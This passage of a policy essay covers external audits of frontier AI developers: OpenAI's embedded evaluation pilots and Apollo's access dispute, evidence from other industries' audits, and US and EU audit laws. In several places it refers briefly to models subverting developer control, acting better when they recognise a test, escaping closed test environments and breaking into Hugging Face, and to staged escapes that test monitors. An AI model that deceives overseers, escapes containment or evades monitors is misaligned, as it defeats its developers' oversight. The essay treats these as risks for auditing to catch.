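Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should have the same access as employees, because tests of finished models come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September.

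OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The pilots focus on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Their terms are evidence of what a developer will agree to when no law compels it, although none of the pilots is a governance audit of who approves releases or what the board sees.

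Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and read selected evaluations and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased.

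OpenAI made valuable concessions in return. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend and the logs don't show it, Apollo can report the failure only if OpenAI confirms it. It is sensible not to publish unverified remarks, since witnesses make mistakes, but this rule gives OpenAI control over part of the evidence in an audit of itself. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest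 and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees can talk freely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who contacts them but is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

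Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissals left colleagues guessing what is allowed, and they stress the need for well-defined procedures for working with outsiders. An approved list could reassure the people on it, who at least know that they may answer questions. But an engineer who isn't on the list now has to identify herself to OpenAI before she can say anything important, and after those dismissals she may well decide not to.

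### Apollo's complaint

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. They would examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's control, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), relevant data, monitoring systems and access to researchers.

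By early December the two sides disagreed about what this meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in its remit.

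If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded bad behaviour, but they couldn't show how OpenAI's models behave when its staff use them. However, Chen did say "initial", and OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment and promised only "selected" models. OpenAI may have meant to start narrowly and widen access later, while Apollo expected enough access from the start to plan its work. A published schedule of which models, records and people Apollo would see for each question, and when, would settle most of the dispute.

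EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that, before complaining about limited access, Apollo had said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The public benefit so far is the complaint itself. Under many confidentiality agreements, Apollo would have had to keep quiet or leave. Because it had the right to discuss its working conditions, outsiders heard about the problem within three weeks of the announcement, while OpenAI could still fix it.

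### Testing whether access is sufficient

How much access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion, and an AAL-1 audit needs far less than an AAL-3 one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building an assessment around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Auditors can use the same approach to test whether they had enough access, by writing down for each claim what evidence would prove it false and whether they could have found it.

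Larkfield claims that nobody switches off the biology filter without approval. A system log entry showing the filter switched off with no matching approval would be evidence against this. An auditor who could read every exemption ticket but not the log might see thousands of documents and still have no chance of finding a breach. The log, the approvals and an hour with the engineer would be enough to check the claim, even without access to the filter's code.

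The share of requests that a company grants is a poor measure of access. Larkfield could approve 58 of 60 requests and refuse only the two that mattered, for the advisory group's messages and the tester's interview. A long delay can have the same effect as a refusal, since an auditor can do little with a file that arrives on the last day of a six-week visit. The auditor should list each important request with its purpose, the date of the answer and, if the company refused it, the conclusion that the refusal weakened.

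Larkfield's directors could also test the auditor's access. Before the audit, they could privately list ten problems they know about, such as a late test or an agent that escaped from a closed environment. Afterwards, they would check how many of the ten had left records that the auditor was free to open. If the auditor could open records of only three, the access was too narrow, but if the auditor could open records of all ten and noticed only three of the problems, the directors need a better auditor. The list would leave out anything that managers had hidden from the directors, so a good result wouldn't rule out concealment.

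Lawsuits sometimes test an auditor's access more harshly years later. If a court makes a developer produce a warning that its auditor never saw, people can check whether the auditor asked for that kind of document and, if the company refused, what reason it gave.

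## Whether audited processes predict safer outcomes

An auditor with full access could establish exactly how Larkfield decides to release a model, but the finding would be of little use if companies with well-run processes had as many accidents as others. Supporters of audits assume that good processes go with better safety. Researchers have tested this assumption, which accident inquiries can't settle, using statistics from factories, hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants.

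If audited companies record fewer accidents than unaudited ones, three explanations are possible, and all can be true at once. Safer companies may be more willing to invite auditors because they expect to pass (a selection effect). Audits may make companies safer. Audits may also change what companies report. A manager might leave an injury out of the log to protect a certificate, while an auditor who insists on complete logs can make a company look more dangerous than before.

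A pure selection effect would be enough for a customer choosing between two developers, who only needs the audit to identify the safer one. The explanation matters more to Larkfield's directors, because they need to know whether an audit would make Larkfield safer.

### Certificates for workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. It required companies to have certain procedures but did not require them to achieve certain results, and it became the basis for the current standard, ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with official injury data for individual American workplaces.

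Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate the effect of certification itself, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek it, then compared how the numbers changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

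This is probably the best evidence for certification, because injuries shouldn't fall by a fifth if certificates produced only paperwork. But researchers can match workplaces only on what they can observe. If a plant hired a manager who cares about safety, and she applied for the certificate and repaired the machines in the same year, researchers might attribute the effect of the repairs to the certificate.

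Luck can produce a similar illusion. In testimony to Congress, the economist David Levine (2012) imagined a hundred firms with average injury rates that adopt a useless safety method. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by chance, and only those firms qualify for official recognition, which requires a below-average rate. The recognised firms can truthfully say that their injuries fell after they adopted the method. AI developers would mislead outsiders in the same way if they published their audits only in years without a serious incident.

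Results elsewhere are more uneven. Macpherson et al. matched 346 Ontario firms that gained a safety certificate with 310 that did not, using data from 2009 to 2020. Injuries that led to lost work time fell 28% more in the certified firms, but injuries without lost time did not fall. This is weak evidence that firms were not relabelling serious injuries as minor ones, which should have made the minor ones rise. The benefit was largest in big construction firms, and the researchers found none outside construction. They also warn that unmeasured differences between firms that get certified and firms that don't may explain part of the result.

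Lo, Pagell and colleagues (*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, 2014) studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety improved most where operations were complex and tightly coupled (trouble in one part spreads quickly to others). This is encouraging because frontier developers fit that description, but engineers understand the hazards of a factory much better than anyone understands those of a frontier model.

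The older research on workplace safety management systems was too limited to support a conclusion. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) searched eight databases for *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*. The results were mostly favourable, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), but the studies were few and of moderate quality, so the reviewers did not recommend for or against any particular system. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination judged the review generally well conducted. Newer studies are larger and more favourable to certification, at least for ordinary injuries.

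### Hospital accreditation

Hospitals are a stricter test because researchers can count deaths. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined 4.2 million admissions of older patients to 4,400 hospitals. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of them, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063.

Among patients with one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The difference was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers set to account for making several comparisons. For six kinds of surgery, the 30-day death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated accredited hospitals slightly lower (3.2 stars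 against 3.4).

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. That is a little too strong for the medical patients, since a gap of 0.4 percentage points, if real, means one fewer death for every 250 admissions. The study also compares private accreditation with state inspection, because state inspectors visited every hospital that had no private accreditor. It therefore suggests that a hospital gains little by paying for the private version, but it can't show that inspection is useless. Lam and colleagues expected richer hospitals to choose accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is, so the small difference is more disappointing.

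Pellegrini (2019), who supports accreditation, reports in a column for the American College of Surgeons that 135 of 170 articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification, and four went against it. Counting articles this way gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect. Pellegrini also argues that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. This is fair to accreditors, but patients may think accreditation should be designed to improve survival.

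A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. The evidence of lower mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of that evidence compares hospitals by how well they met the standards. Across 31 Danish hospitals, for example, mortality was lower at fully accredited hospitals than at partially accredited ones. This suggests that an audit's result can indicate how safe an organization is even if the audit doesn't make it safer.

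*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and found no significant gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety from accreditation. Deaths in hospital may have risen. One possible reason is that accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks rose too, and the researchers doubt that sicker patients fully explain the increase.

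The most revealing hospital study, *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, covered 1,984 American hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. According to a summary by Lam and colleagues, mortality fell for patients admitted during the inspection week and then returned to its usual level. The study compared each hospital with itself, the hospitals didn't choose the inspection dates, and deaths are hard to misreport. Staff apparently changed how they worked while inspectors were present, which saved lives, and then went back to their usual practice. This suggests that audits can change more than paperwork, but also that one visit a year may not be enough to keep a developer careful.

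### Airline audits

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) and keeps a registry of airlines that have passed it. IATA (2026) reported that airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The gap is large, and IATA calls it significant, but the two groups of airlines are very different and the comparison does not adjust for that.

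Aircraft type is the most obvious difference. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), airlines outside the registry fly mainly turboprops, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets. In the extreme case where unregistered airlines flew every turboprop flight that year and their jets had the average jet accident rate, they would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights, and registered airlines about 1.0. The actual rates are very close to these, so aircraft type could in principle account for nearly the whole gap.

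IATA members, nearly all of which are on the registry, also fly turboprops, and their turboprops had only 1.08 accidents per million flights. But members may also have more money, better airports and stricter national regulators. Africa's accident rate was 7.86 and North Asia's was 0.16, a far bigger difference than the one between registered and unregistered airlines. To measure the audit's effect, researchers would have to compare similar airlines in the same region, flying the same aircraft, before and after they joined the registry.

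Fatal accidents are too rare to show much about whether audits predict safety. IATA measures fatality risk by weighting each fatal accident by the share of people on board who died. For airlines not on its audit registry, this risk was 0.00 per million flights in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. These airlines looked safer than audited ones in 2024 and far more dangerous in 2025, even though the industry operates almost 39 million flights a year.

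### Nuclear plants and their staff

Severe nuclear accidents almost never happen, so plant operators have long watched for smaller, more frequent signs of trouble. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) tested whether a staff survey could predict such signs. In the 2010 survey, 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, rated statements on matters such as whether nuclear safety took priority over production. The study compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance that year and again the next.

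Sites with better safety culture scores had fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns in both 2010 and 2011 (the correlations were −0.37 and −0.27, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The overall score was significantly correlated with six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. These correlations were moderate, and safety culture accounted for about 7% to 21% of the variation between sites in most of the measures.

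A survey isn't an audit, though an auditor could easily run one. The direction of cause is also unclear, because workers have good reason to rate their managers badly after repeated recent reactor shutdowns. Some of the measures were inspectors' own judgements of how well people worked and fixed problems, so a correlation between these and the survey results partly reflects agreement between inspectors and staff.

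Nearly everyone says they care about safety, and statements about people's own responsibility for it got an average score of 6.54 out of 7 but predicted very little. Statements about whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems predicted much more, which is useful to know when interviewing AI developers' staff.

### Inspectors sent at random

The most reliable way to remove selection bias is to assign inspections at random. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose which firms to inspect in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The benefit lasted at least five years.

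The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because company logs can be misleading. Levine explained to Congress that inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records.

The study falls slightly short of a randomised trial, although Levine called it one. The researchers didn't have the list of firms that had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison firms by matching. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate, not high. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

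A larger federal programme used a true lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports on 13,251 hazardous workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that led to days off work, over the year of the lottery and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 3% figure is probably an underestimate, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that a federal inspection reduces serious injuries by 9% over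 five years, and that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

These inspectors look at the machines as well as the safety manual, and they can fine a company for a missing guard, whereas a certifier would mainly check that the company has a procedure for finding missing guards. At Larkfield, the nearest equivalent to the inspectors would be an auditor who tests whether the biology filter is on and can make the company turn it back on if it is off. The random inspections are good evidence for that kind of audit, but weak evidence for one that only reads the filter policy.

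### Which studies can separate the explanations

| Study | Could selection explain the result? | Could reporting explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, workplace certificates | Partly, through differences the researchers couldn't observe | Yes, because employers count the injuries |
| Lam and colleagues, hospital accreditation | Unlikely, because selection should have favoured accreditation | Not for deaths |
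| *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* | No | No |
| IATA, airline audits | Yes | Only slightly, because accidents are hard to hide |
| Morrow and colleagues, nuclear safety culture | Yes | Partly, because plants supply some of the data |
| Levine and colleagues, Californian inspections | Probably not | Probably not |
| Arnold Ventures, federal lottery | No | Fuller logs might hide part of the benefit |

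The studies that deal best with selection suggest that inspection has a real but modest effect. The 20% fall in the certification study is larger than any effect measured using the lottery. The two programmes differ, so this doesn't prove that selection inflated the 20% figure, but it is a good reason to treat that figure with caution. None of these studies randomised certification itself.

### From injuries to catastrophes

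Even if audits reduce ordinary injuries by 10% or 20%, there are several reasons to doubt that they reduce catastrophic risk from AI by a similar amount.

A factory manager who fits a handrail can see within a year or two whether fewer people fall. Larkfield might never find out whether its biology filter prevented an attack, so neither the company nor its auditor can learn from results in the same way. AI developers also face threats that can adapt to safeguards, unlike a wet floor. A patient attacker will keep trying new questions, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

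Minor and major accidents can also have different causes, so an audit that reduces falls may do nothing to prevent an explosion. In the nuclear study, the rate of ordinary workplace accidents was the only one of the 11 measures with no significant link to the overall survey score in either year, which fits BP's experience at Texas City.

However, some organisational faults probably contribute to accidents of every size. A company that leaves repairs undone and ignores its testers is likely to have more injuries and more disasters. The link between survey scores and emergency shutdowns supports this, since a shutdown is much closer to a nuclear accident than a minor injury is. It is therefore reasonable to think that a good audit lowers catastrophic risk somewhat, but injury statistics don't show by how much.

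### What a clean decade would show

An alternative is to count catastrophes at frontier developers. Observing six developers for ten years gives 60 developer-years. If each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and these developer-years are independent, the probability of no accident is 0.99 to the power 60, or about 55%. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, it is 0.995 to the power 60, or about 74%.

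A clean decade is therefore the most likely outcome under either risk, so observing one would barely help us tell which risk is correct. Someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should be about 57% confident in the lower one after a clean decade. Even a yearly risk of 4.9% per developer would produce a clean decade about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, we would need 299 clean developer-years, which would take six companies about 50 years.

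Comparing audited with unaudited developers is harder still. Suppose three of the six have audits that halve their risk from 1% to 0.5%, and the other three have none. After ten years, these are the possible results:

| Result after ten years | Probability |
|---|---|
| No accident at any developer | 64% |
| Accidents only at unaudited developers | 22% |
| Accidents only at audited developers | 10% |
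| Accidents in both groups | 4% |

A comparison of audited and unaudited developers would most likely be uninformative, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it would make audits look harmful even if they had halved the risk. By the usual sample-size formula, a study would need about 4,700 developer-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved risk. Six companies would take more than 1,500 years to accumulate enough developer-years for both groups.

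The problem is worse than this arithmetic suggests, because the risk won't stay constant. A decade without incidents would be weak evidence about the next, when models will be stronger. Developers also copy each other's methods, so one mistaken assumption could affect all six at once. Their 60 developer-years would therefore provide less information than 60 independent ones.

### The evidence on AI developers

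No published study appears to compare safety outcomes at audited and unaudited AI developers. Some evidence exists on an earlier step, whether developers act on what outsiders find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of frontier models. Of the findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it credited to the finding.

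This figure is discouraging, but it reflects only what companies announced. A developer that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count among the 154. Most companies have little reason to publicize that an outsider found a weakness in their safeguards. The findings also concern models, and companies might respond differently to an auditor they had hired to examine their decisions. Still, outsiders currently can't tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or didn't fix it, and an auditor who made a follow-up visit could.

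### Precursors that researchers could count

Because catastrophes are too rare, a useful study would have to measure things that happen often and plausibly lead to them. Four candidates come from records that most developers should already have:

| Precursor | What to count | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Late safeguards | Safeguards promised for a release that were not working at launch, and how late they were | A company can promise fewer safeguards |
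| Repeat findings | Faults that the company marked as fixed and an auditor found again within a year | A new auditor may describe an old fault differently |
| Near misses | Agents that escaped from closed tests, or failed only by luck, per million runs | Better monitoring raises the count |
| Overruled objections | Written safety objections that executives overruled, and how many later proved correct | Staff may stop writing objections down |

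Nuclear regulators already use a measure like the count of repeat findings. According to Morrow and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for four or more findings with the same underlying cause within 12 months, and raises a formal issue if it also doubts the plant's efforts to deal with them. Sites with lower survey scores in 2010 were more likely to have such issues in 2011. The commission also counts the safety complaints it receives from plant staff. A sudden rise may mean that staff have stopped trusting the plant's own process, so an AI regulator that received staff reports could watch for similar rises.

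Near-miss counts need the most careful interpretation, because the developer with the best monitoring will report the most. An auditor can partly correct for this by staging model escapes and measuring how many the developer's monitors catch. If the monitors catch half of the staged escapes and ten real ones, there were probably about 20 real ones. The correction works only if the staged escapes are about as hard to notice as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange when models invent unexpected methods.

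These measures would give researchers far more data. If 20% of unaudited releases and 10% of audited ones went out with a late safeguard, a study with about 200 releases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could check whether the precursors predict serious incidents, though whether they predict catastrophes would remain unproven. For example, researchers could compare developers' rates of late safeguards and repeat findings in the year before events like the Hugging Face break-in with their rates in years with fewer serious incidents. Once companies know these rates are being tracked, they will have a reason to make the figures look better, so auditors should take the figures from system logs wherever they can.

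### A study worth running

Randomly assigning audits to whole companies wouldn't work because there are too few of them. Six developers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if audits had no effect, all three audited companies would do better than all three unaudited ones one time in 20.

Randomising releases would be better. Every release would get a document review, and a lottery would decide which ones also got a deeper audit, with auditors rerunning tests and checking live systems. Three months later, researchers who didn't know which releases had been audited more deeply would count late safeguards and near misses from the logs. This would directly test whether the modest sceptics are right that reading documents achieves little. Six developers with 12 releases a year each would take five or six years to provide 400 releases, or less if the study included models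 for internal use. However, the same staff would work on both kinds of release, so lessons from the deeper audits would spread and make the effect of those audits look smaller than it is.

A cheaper study could start almost immediately by copying the one on hospital inspections. Auditors would arrive unannounced on random dates, and researchers would compare logs from the weeks before, during and after each visit to see whether engineers switch the biology filter back on when the auditors appear, and whether it is still on a month later. Regulators have agreed to experiments on auditing before, including one with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

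In either study, the developers should agree in advance to publish the result, whatever it is, along with the number of releases or visits they asked the researchers to exclude.

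## Whether the law should require audits, and who should choose the auditor

Nearly every outside review of a frontier developer so far has been voluntary. Apollo could complain about its access to OpenAI but had no legal right to more. Illinois became the first American state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026.

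Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 but does not require audits.

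### The rules as of December 2026

The American laws and the federal FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The duties in the table apply only to larger companies, which each text defines by revenue or spending.

| Regime | Who is covered | What is audited | Standard | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
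| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance, yearly | Substantial compliance with the Act's framework and transparency rules | The public, a state agency and the Attorney General, all with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Compliance, yearly | Substantial compliance with the developer's own framework | The public and federal officials, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
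| FRONTIER bill, adequacy assessment | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Adequacy, continuously | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department; the public, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day | One year after the first assessor with capacity gets a licence |
| California SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million a year | No audit duty | Developer must follow its own framework | No audit report | $1 million | Since January 2026 |
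| New York RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million a year | No audit duty | Developer must follow its own framework | No audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No outside governance audit; signatories of the Code assess themselves | Adequacy of the framework and adherence to it | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
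| White House accord | Six companies that signed | External audit, with few details | Whether systems work as their designers intended | Not specified | None | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The thresholds produce odd results. A start-up that earns $200 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years would need a compliance audit under the FRONTIER bill but not in Illinois. A laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt under both, however dangerous its model. The FRONTIER bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power.

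California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requires a company to have a policy on outside assessment, but not to undergo an audit.

The EU's Code of Practice covers better questions than the Illinois Act, but companies assess themselves. At least once a year, signatories assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and send the results to the AI Office. They must also have outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so the regulator can do some of an auditor's work. It can also impose much larger fines than the Illinois Act allows. A fine of 3% of turnover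 would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion.

### What an Illinois auditor must report

The engrossed text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency
- any material deviation, the reason for it, and recommendations for better compliance
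- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that those people have
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls comes closest to a full governance audit. At Larkfield, an auditor could use it to check whether the head of safeguards has ever blocked an exemption that account managers wanted for a customer.

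In the rest of the report, the auditor assesses compliance, not adequacy. The Act requires Larkfield to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't say where they should be, so Larkfield could set them absurdly high and still pass. The auditor could criticise the thresholds, but the Act wouldn't oblige Larkfield to change them.

Auditors could also disagree about what "substantially" and "material" mean. Larkfield's executive approved a release 50 minutes before the final biology result arrived. One auditor might call this a material deviation, because the approval was supposed to rest on that result. Another might leave it out, because the result was under the threshold. The Act defines neither word, and it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

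The fines are small enough to weaken the duty. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit, the level at which auditors begin to examine governance seriously, would cost $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit could pay less in fines than a good audit would have cost. Few companies would do this openly, because of the bad publicity and the higher fine the next time. But a company could save just as much by buying a shallow audit, which the Act does little to prevent.

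An honest report can also be expensive for the company that pays for it, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework and the Attorney General can use the report to find violations. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The public may well want reports that help regulators, but the company chooses the auditor, so it has a reason to choose one who won't report violations.

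The Act forbids the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. It doesn't stop Larkfield from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

### Judging adequacy under the FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the FRONTIER bill. Its adequacy assessment has no equivalent in American law.

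The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. This assessor would report to the official and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes were good enough. If new information made an earlier favourable opinion invalid, the assessor would have to report this within a week. This requirement would deal with much of the problem of opinions going out of date when developers replace their models.

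The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also gives assessors a standard for judging safety, which adequacy reviewers have so far lacked. Under this standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Legislatures, unlike auditors, have the authority to set such a limit.

This may not be the right limit. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that bet, especially those who would share the danger but get little of the money. The test also requires the assessor to estimate a model's benefits. An expert on biological weapons has no special knowledge of how much a model will speed up drug research, and the developer,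 which has plenty of data on this, has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

Under the bill, an assessor who thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for ignoring either. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor who found something alarming could only record it.

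Assessors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues wanted protection for auditors who act in good faith, but this immunity would also protect careless ones. The main threat to a careless assessor would be losing its licence, which the government would have to revoke if the assessor approved models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards and gave no warning.

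If the bill became law in June 2027, officials could spend 180 days writing regulations. If they licensed the first assessor three months later, developers might not have to hire one until March 2029.

The FRONTIER bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER bill before the current session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

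### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution".

The audits in the voluntary safety pact may not be governance audits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could do that by testing models, without asking who approved them or what the board knew.

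The accord gave no dates, so the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in December. By the end of that month, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that by 31 January 2027 each company must have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. An auditor hired at the end of December will have little to tell directors a month later, so the committees will probably rely on management's account at their first meeting.

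The accord could still matter more than its wording suggests. It will create audit contracts, and perhaps audit reports, a year before Illinois requires any. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, what the companies accept from their auditors in 2027 could become the starting point for the law.

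### Whether the state laws will survive

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to set state law aside.

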